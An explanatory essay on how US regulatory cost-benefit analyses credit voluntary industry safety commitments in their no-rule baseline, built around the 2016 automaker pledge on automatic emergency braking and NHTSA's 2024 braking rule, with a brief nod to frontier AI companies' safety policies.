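# Counting voluntary industry safety commitments in the no-rule baseline of a regulation, from automatic braking to frontier AI

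## What a no-rule baseline is and how voluntary promises change it

Before a US federal agency issues a major rule, it writes a regulatory impact analysis, which estimates the rule's benefits and costs. The analyst calculates both by forecasting the world with the rule and the world without it, then subtracting one from the other. The forecast without the rule is the no-rule baseline, and nobody can check it against real outcomes if the agency issues the rule.

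Voluntary promises make this forecast harder. Carmakers had promised to fit automatic brakes years before the 2024 federal rule on automatic braking, and companies that train the most capable AI models have published policies on testing for catastrophic risks. The more fully companies would keep such promises without a rule, the less a rule requiring the same thing changes. The analyst has to assume some level of compliance, and the rule's estimated value can vary several-fold depending on that assumption.

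### Why agencies write these analyses

The duty comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. Presidents can cancel such orders at will, but Dudley (2025) points out in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* that this one has survived with only minor amendments. Under the order, agencies assess the costs and benefits of the available alternatives, "including the alternative of not regulating", and pick the approach with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires something else. Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, stresses that the analysis only informs the decision. Officials also weigh the law, politics, practicality and who gains or loses.

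The requirement is still in force. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, on what independent regulatory agencies, including the nuclear regulator, must do under the order. In November 2026 Speck's *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* relayed a complaint by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that the White House's mandatory cost-benefit analysis gives little useful guidance on tax and transfer rules.

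### What Circular A-4 asks of a baseline

OMB's instructions for writing the analysis are in Circular A-4, which dates from September 2003. OMB replaced it with a much longer version in November 2023. An executive order printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 6 February 2025 directed OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one, and OMB did so by memorandum six days later. The 2003 text appears to still be in force, since OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, has no later entry on the Circular. However, Cordes (2026), one of eight invited peer reviewers of the revision, thought that research on regulatory analysis had grown enough by 2023 to justify a substantial update.

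In the 2003 text OMB defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action. It gives analysts four factors to consider:

- how the market will evolve;
- changes in outside factors that affect the expected benefits and costs;
- changes in regulations, whether from the same agency or from other government bodies;
- how far regulated companies comply with other regulations.

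An analyst may forecast that the future will resemble the present, but must then include the future effects of current government programs. When more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice would significantly change the results, OMB advises analysts to consider using several baselines. Analysts must always measure benefits and costs against the same baseline.

OMB's four factors do not include voluntary action, but they are only examples, so an analyst can still count a promise, most naturally as part of how the market will evolve. The factor on compliance concerns regulations, though, and OMB gives no advice on judging whether a company will keep a voluntary promise. Elsewhere in the Circular, in a passage that Dudley reproduces, OMB sets a presumption against mandatory quality standards where voluntary ones could adequately deal with the problem. That passage helps an analyst decide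 whether to regulate, but not how many lives to subtract from a rule's benefits because companies would have saved them anyway. Agencies have had to work this out for themselves, and the nuclear regulator even wrote a procedure in which analysts do the calculation once with no credit for voluntary action and once with full credit.

Agencies have not always handled even the ordinary baseline well. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, graded the analyses of 72 rules from 2008 to 2010 on how well each described the likely state of the world, now and in the future, without federal intervention. The average was 2.4 out of 5. Four analyses scored zero because their baseline was unclear or missing, and another 15 scored one because the agency asserted a baseline without evidence. These grades are old and do not specifically measure how agencies treated voluntary promises.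 Still, about a quarter of the analyses had no supported baseline to which the agency could have added such promises.

### Whittington's case for a moving baseline

Dale Whittington, a specialist in benefit-cost analysis, devoted his comments on OMB's 2023 draft to the baseline, which he thinks rarely gets the attention it deserves. Most of the argument over the draft was about other issues, such as discount rates and whether to count effects outside the United States. One of his five suggestions was to rename OMB's "analytic baseline" the "dynamic baseline". To him, "analytic" suggested a technical matter with one agreed answer. He preferred "dynamic" because the analyst is forecasting conditions that will change over the years and that people may reasonably dispute.

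His example is a pollutant that no one has regulated. Emissions are rising, and the analyst has low, medium and high forecasts for them. The regulator then caps emissions at today's level. The cap's effect in any year is the gap between the forecast and the cap, so it grows over time and depends on the forecast. Suppose emissions are 100 tons today and will reach 110 tons in ten years on the low forecast, or 150 on the high one. In that year, the cap prevents 10 tons on the low forecast and 50 on the high one.

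As companies carry out a voluntary promise to adopt a safeguard, harm in the no-rule baseline falls, so a rule would prevent less harm each year. If they later drop the promise, the baseline rises again. An analyst who assumes adoption will stay at today's level will miss both changes.

OMB defended its term partly by saying that present conditions may continue. Whittington answered that assuming no change is also a forecast. He seems right, and this matters for voluntary promises, because a baseline in which companies keep doing what they do now requires predicting how particular companies will behave for a decade or more.

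Whittington also asked for several baselines as standard practice, because the future is uncertain and because affected groups may hold different views of it, in which case the analysis should include each group's baseline. He warns that an analyst can make a rule look good or bad by picking a baseline that makes its benefits large or small. Showing several baselines makes that choice visible. Whittington claims only that this reduces the problem to some extent, which is fair, since an official who sees three baselines still has to decide which to believe. The advice still applies now that the 2023 Circular is no longer in force, because the 2003 text also allows alternative baselines.

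Another of his distinctions, which he drew for successive government rules, also applies to promises. When a regulator tightens an existing cap, an analyst can measure what the tightening adds, or what the old and new caps achieve together compared with no cap. Both measurements are sensible, but they give different answers. Similarly, an analyst can compare a world with both the promise and the rule to a world with only the promise, or to a world with neither. Only the first comparison gives the effect of issuing the rule.

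### Credit and the quantities behind it

Here, credit means the share of a voluntary promise's protection that the baseline assumes companies will deliver without the rule, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The analyst needs four other quantities to set the credit and convert it into lives or dollars.

Coverage is the share of the relevant companies, products or risk to which the promise applies. Effectiveness is how much the promised safeguard reduces harm when a company carries it out. Together they fix how much protection the promise offers on paper. Adherence is the degree to which companies do what the promise, as now worded, says. Persistence is the chance that the promise stays in force, at its present strength, through the years of the analysis. These last two determine how much of the paper protection arrives, and so they set the credit. In the simplest form:

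harm prevented without the rule = harm at stake × coverage × effectiveness × credit

credit = adherence × persistence

The multiplication is a simplification, because a promise that lapses halfway through the period still has some effect in the first half. A careful analyst would estimate persistence year by year. A simple average of adherence across companies can also mislead. If one company is responsible for 80% of the risk and keeps half of its promise, while another is responsible for 20% and keeps all of it, their average adherence is 75%, but only 60% when weighted by risk.

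Weakening a promise is easily confused with non-adherence. Suppose a company has promised to test every product before sale. If it rewrites the promise to cover only products it considers risky, it has weakened the promise and can comply fully while testing far less. It fails to adhere if it keeps the original text but sells an untested product. Anyone can detect weakening by comparing the published versions, but detecting non-adherence usually takes inside knowledge or an inspection.

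The two also enter the calculation in different places. A past weakening has already reduced what the current text offers, so it belongs in coverage or effectiveness. It is also evidence about persistence, because a company that has rewritten its promise once may do so again. Lowering adherence as well would count the same event twice.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety device would prevent 40 of 100 deaths if every car had it, and carmakers keep a promise to fit it to 90% of cars. Without a rule, the device prevents 36 deaths and 64 people die. A rule that puts it in every car reduces deaths to 60. The rule saves 4 lives, not 40, and adds only the cost of the last 10% of the devices, since carmakers would have bought the rest anyway.

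The table shows how this changes the totals if fitting every car costs $200 million and the agency values each death prevented at $10 million. It covers full credit, the case just described, and lower levels of credit, and it assumes that everyone obeys the rule.

| Credit | Cars with the device, no rule | Lives the rule saves | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4 | $40m | $20m | $20m |
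| 0.75 | 67.5% | 13 | $130m | $65m | $65m |
| 0.5 | 45% | 22 | $220m | $110m | $110m |
| 0 | 0% | 40 | $400m | $200m | $200m |

Net benefits fall by nine-tenths between no credit and full credit, but benefits remain twice the costs in every row because credit reduces both by the same proportion. Anyone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the promise made no difference. This is one reason to heed the warning in the rescinded 2023 version of OMB's *Circular No. A-4* that the ratio is not a meaningful guide to the size of net benefits.

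The table's results are also very sensitive to changes in credit near 1. Cutting credit from 1 to 0.75 more than triples the lives that the rule saves. When a promise covers nearly everything, giving it full credit leaves little for the rule to add, so even modest doubt about the promise greatly increases the rule's estimated benefit.

The ratio does change if the promised part differs from the rest in cost or effectiveness. Carmakers might have chosen the models where the device was easy to install, so that the first 90% cost $150 million and the last 10% would cost $50 million. The rule then yields $40 million of benefits at a cost of $50 million and fails the cost-benefit test, although the device's benefits exceed its costs across the whole fleet. Or the cars left out might be the more dangerous ones and account for 10 of the 40 preventable deaths. At the original cost, the rule then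 yields $100 million of benefits for $20 million. Because companies choose what to promise, there is little reason to expect the remaining part to resemble the average.

When some of a rule's costs are fixed, the credit given to voluntary promises can determine whether its benefits exceed its costs. If the rule adds $30 million of certification work regardless of how many cars already have the device, it produces a net gain of $170 million with no credit and a net loss of $10 million with full credit. If all costs and benefits scale with the number of cars that still need the device, credit changes the size of the net gain but cannot turn it into a loss.

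### Two ways to be wrong

An agency that ignores real voluntary action will report 40 lives saved when the true figure is 4. It takes credit for what carmakers did on their own and may issue a rule whose fixed costs exceed anything the rule adds. It also overstates the costs, which has become a practical concern because the order that revived the 2003 Circular requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to offset a new rule's incremental costs by eliminating existing costs tied to at least ten older rules. An agency thus has a reason to give voluntary action little credit if it wants its rule to look valuable, or a lot if it wants the rule to look cheap.

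If the agency trusts an empty promise, it makes the opposite mistake. It reports that the rule would save 4 lives when it would save 40, and it may drop the rule or never propose it, in which case deaths that the rule would have prevented will occur. Someone is more likely to discover this error, by counting the cars that lack the device, but by then the deaths have happened. The first error may never be discovered, because once the rule is in force, every car has the device and no one can observe how many would have had it anyway.

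Both errors arise because today's adoption figures don't show what companies would do without the prospect of a rule. The baseline describes a world in which the agency does not issue the rule, but companies may be keeping their promise partly because they fear it will. Without that threat, fewer might keep it. Some may also be fitting the device early because they expect the rule. In that case the rule is already having an effect, and an analyst who treats current sales as purely voluntary will credit the promise with too much. How much either happens depends on why the companies made the promise.

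## The 2016 automatic braking commitment and the refusal to regulate

The prospect of a rule was only one of several reasons carmakers had to promise automatic emergency braking (AEB). They already faced pressure to fit it from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. By September 2015, ten carmakers had pledged to make AEB standard, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT and IIHS Announce Historic Commitment from 10 Automakers* (2015). That October, NHTSA agreed to start work on an AEB rule for heavy trucks. In November it added AEB to the features it recommends to buyers in its New Car Assessment Program, which also produces the five-star safety ratings.

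On 13 January 2016 Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen petitioned NHTSA to require AEB on all light vehicles. They wanted three technologies: forward collision warning, automatic braking when the driver does nothing, and brake support that adds force when the driver brakes too gently. On 17 March NHTSA and IIHS announced that 20 carmakers with more than 99% of US sales had voluntarily committed to the first two technologies, but not to brake support. NHTSA denied the petition in January 2017.

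### What the carmakers promised

NHTSA's research chief put the companies' letters on the public record in Beuse (2016), *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology*. In the letters, each company "independently and voluntarily commits", but the companies worked from a shared template. Ford's letter still has the placeholder "(Name of automaker)" in one paragraph.

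The braking test uses a stationary car as the target. A system passes if its average speed reduction over five runs is more than 10 mph in either a 12 mph test or a 24 mph test, or more than 5 mph in both. Summaries by NHTSA and IIHS give the higher test speed as 25 mph. A system that slows a car from 12 mph to just under 2 mph qualifies even if it doesn't slow the car at all in the 24 mph test. The warning must come at least 2.4 seconds before impact when the car ahead is braking, and at least 2 seconds before impact when the car ahead is moving more slowly. The companies left out NHTSA's warning test for a stopped car.

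Each carmaker promised to make such a system standard on "substantially all" its light vehicles, which the letters define as 95%. The deadline for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds was the production year from 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2023. Vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, such as large pickups, had until the production year starting in September 2025. Companies could take two extra years for manual-transmission cars and could exclude from the count police and emergency vehicles and some models due for redesign or retirement within 12 months.

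By 31 October each year, starting in 2017, each company would report the share of its vehicles that conformed. Once it reached the target, it would stop reporting and expect others to treat its obligations as fulfilled. The template sets no penalty for missing the target and no duty to recall a car whose system fails the tests. It also does not require a company to stay above 95% afterwards, which matters for judging whether compliance will last.

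The template expressly leaves NHTSA free to pursue other initiatives on AEB, so the companies did not make their promise conditional on the agency refraining from regulation.

### The petitioners' objections and NHTSA's reply

In a May 2016 letter, Consumer Watchdog (2016) and its fellow petitioners objected to almost every term of the commitment. They wrote that no one could enforce it and that companies could abandon it at will, without telling the public. It left out one vehicle in 20 even before exemptions, and NHTSA had not published how many vehicles the exemptions covered. They considered the tests far too easy, since Honda was already selling cars that could stop from 40 mph before hitting a stationary vehicle. The petitioners feared that such low targets would keep the technology at a poor standard for a decade. They also accused NHTSA of negotiating behind closed doors to avoid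 a rule, and pointed out that a rulemaking would have required the agency to publish a regulatory impact analysis.

Some of the letter's objections were wrong or did not come true. It was wrong that the companies had not undertaken to report anything, since the template includes yearly reports. The technology also did not freeze. By 2022 most carmakers' standard systems earned IIHS's top rating, one level above what the commitment required, and many could detect pedestrians. The objections about enforcement and the weakness of the tests were accurate.

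NHTSA denied the petition "without prejudice" in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017). It expected the commitment, its own ratings and those of IIHS and Consumer Reports to produce benefits "substantially similar" to those of the requested rule, so it saw no evidence of a market failure, which Executive Order 12866 asks agencies to identify before they regulate. It also worried that setting a standard early could hold back a fast-changing technology, and it wanted to spend its staff time on other rules. It promised to keep monitoring the carmakers in case a rule proved necessary.

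NHTSA also argued that the promise would make AEB standard sooner than a rule would, by as many as three years, possibly more. IIHS estimated that having it three years earlier would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. The petitioners had quoted the Transportation Secretary as saying that rulemaking takes three to four years, while the carmakers' first deadline was more than six years away. The estimates differed partly because NHTSA included the research before a rule and the time companies need to comply after it. But NHTSA's own range for the whole process was six to ten years, or 2022 to 2026 counting from the petition, so a quick rule might have made AEB standard at about the same time as the promise. The three-year gain depends on the rule taking until 2025, which NHTSA (2016) gave in its fact sheet as the earliest realistic date.

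In effect, NHTSA gave the promise nearly full credit without forecasting how many vehicles would have AEB with and without a rule. Its notice reports an upturn in installation but gives no figures, and the carmakers' first yearly reports were not due until nine months later. NHTSA added that the petitioners had not shown that the benefits would differ. That seems unfair, since their letter had described the missing technology and the weaker tests in detail. The letter also cites NHTSA's 2014 estimates that brake support alone would save 25 lives a year, compared with 40 for automatic braking and about 100 for all three technologies together. The promise did not cover brake support, so saving those 25 lives depended on the ratings.

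Later figures suggest the ratings were not enough. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, its 2023 proposal for an AEB rule, NHTSA reported that about 90% of new light vehicles had AEB but only about 65% met the braking tests in its ratings program. The petitioners had wanted those tests to be compulsory, so the equipment rate overstated how close the voluntary measures had come to what they asked for. NHTSA also noted that electronic stability control and rear visibility, two earlier technologies, had reached only about 70% of vehicles while they were in the program. These figures do not prove that the 2017 forecast was wrong for 2022, because a rule might not have been in force by then.

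### How the carmakers delivered

Progress was uneven at first. In NHTSA's first yearly report, Audi had conforming AEB on 73% of its 2017 vehicles, while Ford had it on 2% and Porsche on none. The table gives the percentages for eight carmakers from that report and two later IIHS reports, *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). The percentages cover vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and may exclude those with manual transmissions. The last three columns are for production years ending on 31 August.

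| Carmaker | 2017 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi | 73 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Ford | 2 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Stellantis (earlier Fiat Chrysler) | 6 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| General Motors | 20 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Maserati | 30 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 59 | 70 | 96 |

Four carmakers put AEB on more than 95% of their vehicles in the 2018–19 production year. By August 2020 ten had done so, but five of the 20 still had AEB on fewer than half of their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Fifteen had reached the target by August 2022. The last five, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati and Porsche, reached it in the final production year allowed, so all 20 met the first deadline.

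Carmakers' low rates in 2020 were a poor predictor of failure. Stellantis went from 43% to 96% in a single year. Carmakers change equipment when they redesign a model, so a low rate a few years before a deadline is weak evidence of bad faith.

The carmakers, however, supplied these figures themselves and attested that their systems passed the tests. When a company stopped reporting, IIHS repeated its last number. Honda reached 96% in 2021, slipped to 93% in 2022 because of supply chain problems, and recovered to 100% the next year. If it had stopped reporting after 2021, the published table would have continued to show 96%. The figures would therefore not necessarily show whether a company had dropped AEB from some models after meeting the target.

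The evidence is thinner for heavier vehicles. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had AEB on all their vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, Ford on 78%, Stellantis on 47% and General Motors on 6%. IIHS still counted General Motors as meeting the 2025 threshold, because it applied the 95% to a company's whole output rather than to the heavier vehicles separately. A company whose heavier vehicles make up 4% of its output could therefore reach 96% without fitting AEB to any of them. An analyst who read the 2025 date as a promise to equip those vehicles would overstate what the commitment covers.

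The production year for the 2025 target ended on 31 August 2026, and any company that had not yet met it was due to report by the end of October. There appear to be no later public figures. On IIHS's reading, four of the five makers of heavier vehicles had met the threshold by 2023, so they may have had no reason to report again.

IIHS now expects the commitment to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, well above its first estimate. These figures need their own baseline, one without the commitment, because some of those crashes would probably have been prevented anyway. By the petitioners' account, Volvo planned to have AEB on every model by 2018 and Toyota on 25 of its 30 models by 2017, years before the commitment required it.

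### Would the promise survive without the threat of a rule?

If carmakers made the promise to head off a rule, they might have been expected to lose interest once the petition was denied. Segerson and Miceli's economic model in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* offers some support for this. In the model, a polluter can agree to voluntary cuts or risk legislation. Some agreement always benefits both sides, but the size of the cut depends on how likely the legislation is.

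A hypothetical company faces a 40% chance of a rule that would cost it $100 million. It gains by spending up to $40 million on a voluntary programme that would remove that risk entirely. If the chance of a rule falls to 10%, the most it would spend is $10 million, so a $30 million programme is no longer worthwhile. Nothing in a promise like the carmakers' would stop the company from cutting back.

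There is some evidence that companies behave this way. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that US companies released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, which is indirect, since members may also be customers who prefer cleaner companies. Suijs et al. (2019) modelled companies deciding what to disclose under the threat of stricter rules, and found that free-riding may be an important reason why self-regulation fails. A carmaker could similarly hope that its competitors would fit enough AEB to satisfy NHTSA. The commitment partly guarded against this by setting the same target for every company and publishing each one's rate.

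There are also good reasons to expect the promise to last. A carmaker that has already designed sensors into its models would save much less by dropping AEB than it would have saved by never adding it. Ratings reward AEB whether or not a rule is coming, and buyers who are used to it may not accept a car without it. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, found that more uncertainty about whether a rule will come can increase self-regulation as well as reduce it. They concluded that this casts doubt on the usual view that only a strong, credible threat makes companies act.

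The carmakers' conduct after January 2017 suggests that the promise persisted, at least among the leaders. Ten of them reached 95% by August 2020, before NHTSA announced in spring 2021 that it planned an AEB rule for light vehicles. The evidence from the slower companies is less clear. Eight of them reached the target only after August 2021, by which time the rule was on NHTSA's agenda, and Congress ordered one that November. Their deadline was also close, so they might have acted because of the promise, the coming rule or both. The threat of a rule had also never disappeared, because NHTSA had denied the petition without prejudice and said it would keep watching. The history therefore shows that the promise survived a weaker threat, but not what would have happened if carmakers had been sure that no rule would ever come.

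The Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for its own analysts lists avoiding regulation among the reasons companies act voluntarily (EPA, 2024). It tells analysts to account for voluntary action in the baseline and state what they assume companies will do next. Analysts may include reductions they expect to occur without the new rule. EPA warns that these can be hard to distinguish from steps companies take because they expect the rule, and suggests testing different assumptions when the uncertainty is large. It also notes that a new rule could affect participation in a voluntary programme that companies joined because of the threat of regulation, but gives no method for estimating how much of a promise companies would keep if that threat disappeared.

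Two other parts of the guidance help a little. EPA tells analysts to assume that companies will adopt measures that pay for themselves, unless they have evidence otherwise. That supports crediting AEB on cars whose buyers want it, whatever first prompted the promise. Analysts can also assume in the baseline that companies will meet an international standard without EPA action, but they have to justify it. The same rule for voluntary promises would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to count them, whereas NHTSA put it on the petitioners in 2017.

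An analyst also has to decide what "no rule" means. The agency might decline to act now but keep the option open, as NHTSA did in 2017, or rule out regulating for good. A promise that depends on the threat of regulation deserves more credit in the first case. The choice probably made little difference for ordinary cars by the time NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) confirmed the rule it had adopted that May, since nearly all of them already had some form of AEB. It could matter a great deal for heavier pickups, because General Motors had equipped only 6% of its vehicles in that class and had yet to bear most of the cost of fitting AEB to them.

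## How the 2024 automatic braking rule counted the commitment

When NHTSA issued its automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule in May 2024, it assumed that all new cars would have AEB even without the rule, but that the systems would not have to meet a minimum performance standard. In effect, it gave carmakers full credit for installing AEB but did not credit them with any improvement beyond what they had promised.

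### What the rule requires

The rule covers vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, and most carmakers must comply from 1 September 2029. Every new vehicle must have forward collision warning, automatic braking and the brake support that carmakers left out of the 2016 commitment.

The bigger change is in the performance required. A car could pass the 2016 tests and still hit the vehicle in front. Under the rule, as NHTSA announced it, a car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. Its brakes must also come on automatically at up to 90 mph when it is about to hit another vehicle, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. The commitment had no pedestrian test, whereas NHTSA will test pedestrian braking in both daylight and darkness.

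### The baseline for costs

In the preamble, the explanatory text published with the rule, NHTSA describes its baseline for costs as "all new light vehicles being equipped with AEB with no performance standard". The rule's cost is the cost of what carmakers would have to add to those vehicles to meet the standard.

Since the baseline already includes basic AEB, its cameras, radars and braking hardware add nothing to the rule's estimated cost. NHTSA then counts the cost of a software upgrade for every new vehicle, including any that might meet the standard without one. It also counts the cost of an extra radar for about 5% of vehicles, because some systems rely on a single camera. NHTSA based that share on its test data, carmakers' reports to its ratings program and a discussion with Bosch, a parts supplier. The total is about $354 million a year in 2020 dollars. That is around $23 per vehicle,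 according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a report to Congress by its audit office.

In its cost summary, NHTSA does not mention the 2016 commitment or explain why it assumed in its baseline that all vehicles would have AEB, when only about 90% of those built in 2022 had it. Elsewhere in the preamble, it attributes the 90% to the commitment. In the environmental assessment printed with the rule, it says that carmakers "would continue to add AEB systems voluntarily" if it took no action. Together, these passages imply, but do not state, that NHTSA was counting the commitment.

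A baseline of 100% is slightly higher than the 95% that carmakers had promised. It was still a reasonable forecast for ordinary cars in 2029 and later, because all 20 companies had passed 95% by August 2023. It was less reliable for large pickups and vans, where General Motors had reached only 6%. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that Stellantis has since reached 100% in that class, up from 47% in 2023. It gives no new figure for General Motors, which had already met the commitment based on its total output. If General Motors still leaves AEB off many heavy pickups, the rule will cost more and prevent more crashes than NHTSA estimated.

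NHTSA also assumed that carmakers would keep fitting AEB indefinitely, which goes beyond what they had promised. In the credit formula's terms, it set adherence and persistence at 1. It didn't need to decide whether the promise, the safety ratings or buyers' expectations had led carmakers to fit AEB, as long as none of these was likely to disappear.

### The baseline for benefits

NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries over the lifetime of the vehicles built in one model year, though it describes these totals as yearly figures. They are comparable with the yearly cost because both cover one model year's vehicles.

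To estimate how many casualties the rule would prevent, NHTSA first counted the casualties in crashes that AEB could affect. It included rear-end crashes only if they involved two light vehicles and the striking vehicle was going straight at less than about 90 mph. It included pedestrians struck by the front of a single light vehicle going straight. The table compares the yearly average of those casualties for 2016 to 2019 with the number NHTSA expected the rule to prevent.

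| Type of crash | Deaths a year | Deaths prevented | Injuries a year | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 394 | 124 (31%) | 142,611 | 21,649 (15%) |
| Pedestrian | 2,642 | 238 (9%) | 17,689 | 2,672 (15%) |

Most cars on the road in those years had no AEB. To measure benefits against a baseline in which every new car has AEB, NHTSA would have had to subtract the casualties that existing systems would prevent anyway. In its summary of benefits, NHTSA did not explain how it did this or what braking performance it assumed for existing systems, and it left the detailed calculation to the separate Final Regulatory Impact Analysis.

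NHTSA's results suggest that it subtracted at least some of the benefits of existing AEB systems from its estimate for the rule. NHTSA cites an IIHS estimate that AEB halves rear-end crashes compared with having no AEB. If NHTSA had measured benefits from a world without AEB, a much stricter standard should have prevented at least half of the injuries, but NHTSA estimates 15%. The rule also prevents a larger share of rear-end deaths than of rear-end injuries, as one would expect if existing systems already dealt with many of the slower, less deadly crashes. This evidence isn't proof, because NHTSA may have assumed that AEB works less well than IIHS found, and a fall in crashes need not produce an equal fall in injuries.

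NHTSA then converted the casualties into money, at about $11.9 million per death and smaller amounts for injuries, depending on severity, for a total of $9.19 billion. Since the crashes would be spread over the vehicles' lifetimes, NHTSA discounted this to $7.61 billion at a 3% rate and $6.18 billion at 7%. Subtracting the costs leaves net benefits of $7.26 billion at 3% or $5.82 billion at 7%.

### What giving no credit would have done

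If NHTSA had ignored voluntary action altogether, it would have counted the cost of basic AEB on every car and the benefit of the crashes that basic AEB prevents. The rule's estimated costs and benefits would both have been higher, but not by the same proportion.

Suppose carmakers build 15 million light vehicles a year, which is about what NHTSA's costs imply, and a basic system costs $200 per vehicle. Suppose basic AEB also prevents 70,000 injuries, about half of the rear-end total, and preventing each one is worth $100,000 after discounting. The $200 and the $100,000 are made up for illustration, and the calculation leaves out any deaths that basic AEB prevents. The table adds these amounts to NHTSA's figures at the 3% discount rate, assuming NHTSA had already subtracted the benefits of basic AEB.

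| Baseline | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits | Benefits ÷ costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles have basic AEB | $7.6bn | $0.35bn | $7.3bn | 21.5 |
| 90% have it, as in 2022 | $8.3bn | $0.65bn | $7.7bn | 13 |
| None have it | $14.6bn | $3.35bn | $11.3bn | 4.4 |
| All have it for costs, none for benefits | $14.6bn | $0.35bn | $14.3bn | 41 |

If the baseline gives the voluntary commitment no credit, the rule's estimated net benefits rise but its benefit-cost ratio falls. The ratio falls because the equipment carmakers had already promised costs far more per car than the software the rule adds. If a basic system cost more than about $470, net benefits would fall too.

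Freezing the baseline at 90% makes little difference to net benefits but nearly doubles the costs. A carmaker objecting to the rule's cost would therefore have had some reason to prefer the 90% baseline, although it makes the industry's record look worse.

The last row shows that net benefits nearly double if an analyst counts the promise in the baseline for costs or benefits but not both. The mistake would be hard to spot in a summary. Circular A-4's instruction to measure benefits and costs against the same baseline is meant to prevent it, so it would have helped if NHTSA had stated its baseline for benefits as clearly as the one for costs.

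NHTSA was less careful in its announcement than in its cost estimate. The announcement described the rule as making AEB standard "rather than a luxury", but under NHTSA's own baseline, AEB would have been standard without the rule, and the rule added better braking.

### Why presence counted and better performance did not

An analyst can credit a promise for the presence of a safeguard (whether the product has it) or for its performance (how well it works). The 2016 commitment was mostly about presence, though it included a very easy performance test.

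The commitment therefore did little about the most serious crashes. NHTSA found that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur at speeds above 25 mph, roughly the top speed in the commitment's tests. About two-thirds of the deaths NHTSA expects the rule to prevent are of pedestrians, whom the commitment did not cover. Even if every carmaker kept its promise, an analyst could expect the commitment to provide little of this protection.

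Carmakers could still have improved their systems for other reasons, such as earning better safety ratings, but NHTSA expected some vehicles to go without these improvements. Only about 65% of new vehicles met even the easier braking tests in its ratings program, and adoption of stability control and rear visibility technology had stalled at about 70% of vehicles under the same program. NHTSA was even more doubtful about pedestrian braking because it protects people other than the car's buyer.

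The 70% figure is good evidence about the effect of ratings but weak evidence about the effect of voluntary commitments. AEB adoption rose well past 70% under the commitment, which had a target, a deadline and published results for each company. NHTSA would have had a much harder time dismissing a similar commitment on stopping from 62 mph or detecting pedestrians at night. Carmakers had made no such commitment, so ratings were the right comparison.

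Giving no credit for better performance was probably still a little harsh. In NHTSA's own tests, many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid the target car or the pedestrian dummy, even at speeds above those in the agency's existing test procedures. In 2024 IIHS introduced a tougher test, with higher speeds and with motorcycles and semitrailers as targets, and it reports that manufacturers have responded. In the 2023 proposal, NHTSA had said only that waiting for the market "would be unlikely to result in all vehicles having improved AEB", which is a much weaker claim than that no vehicle would have it.

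A better baseline would have forecast how many cars would meet the standard without the rule. If a fifth would have done so by 2029, the rule's costs and benefits would each be about a fifth lower, and net benefits at the 3% discount rate would be about $5.8 billion instead of $7.3 billion. Benefits would still far exceed costs after a modest adjustment like this, because the software is so cheap compared with the harm it prevents.

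### What the baseline could decide

In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress required the Transportation Department to mandate forward collision warning and AEB on all passenger vehicles. NHTSA described a "no action" alternative but said it could not adopt it. Even if giving the voluntary commitment full credit had eliminated the rule's net benefits, NHTSA would still have had to issue a rule of some kind. The AEB case therefore shows how an agency counted a commitment, but not how it would act if the commitment meant that a rule would add little benefit.

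NHTSA still had to choose how strict to make the standard. It compared four versions, each adding a requirement to the one before. The table's count of lives includes injuries, which NHTSA converted into an equivalent number of deaths. The ranges reflect the two discount rates.

| Version | Equivalent lives saved | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for vehicles ahead only | 314–388 | $3.40–4.28bn |
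| Also pedestrians in daylight | 384–473 | $4.23–5.30bn |
| Also pedestrians in darkness (chosen) | 517–638 | $5.82–7.26bn |
| Also pedestrians when the car is turning | 555–684 | $4.18–5.73bn |

The strictest version would save the most lives, but NHTSA assumed it would need two more cameras per vehicle, and the extra cost outweighed the extra benefit. The agency chose the version with the largest net benefits.

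All four versions put AEB on every car, so crediting the basic system takes the same amount off the benefits and costs of each one and leaves this ranking unchanged. The ranking could have been different if NHTSA had credited performance. For example, if it had expected carmakers to make pedestrian braking work at night anyway, requiring it would have added little to the daylight version.

### The carmakers' objections

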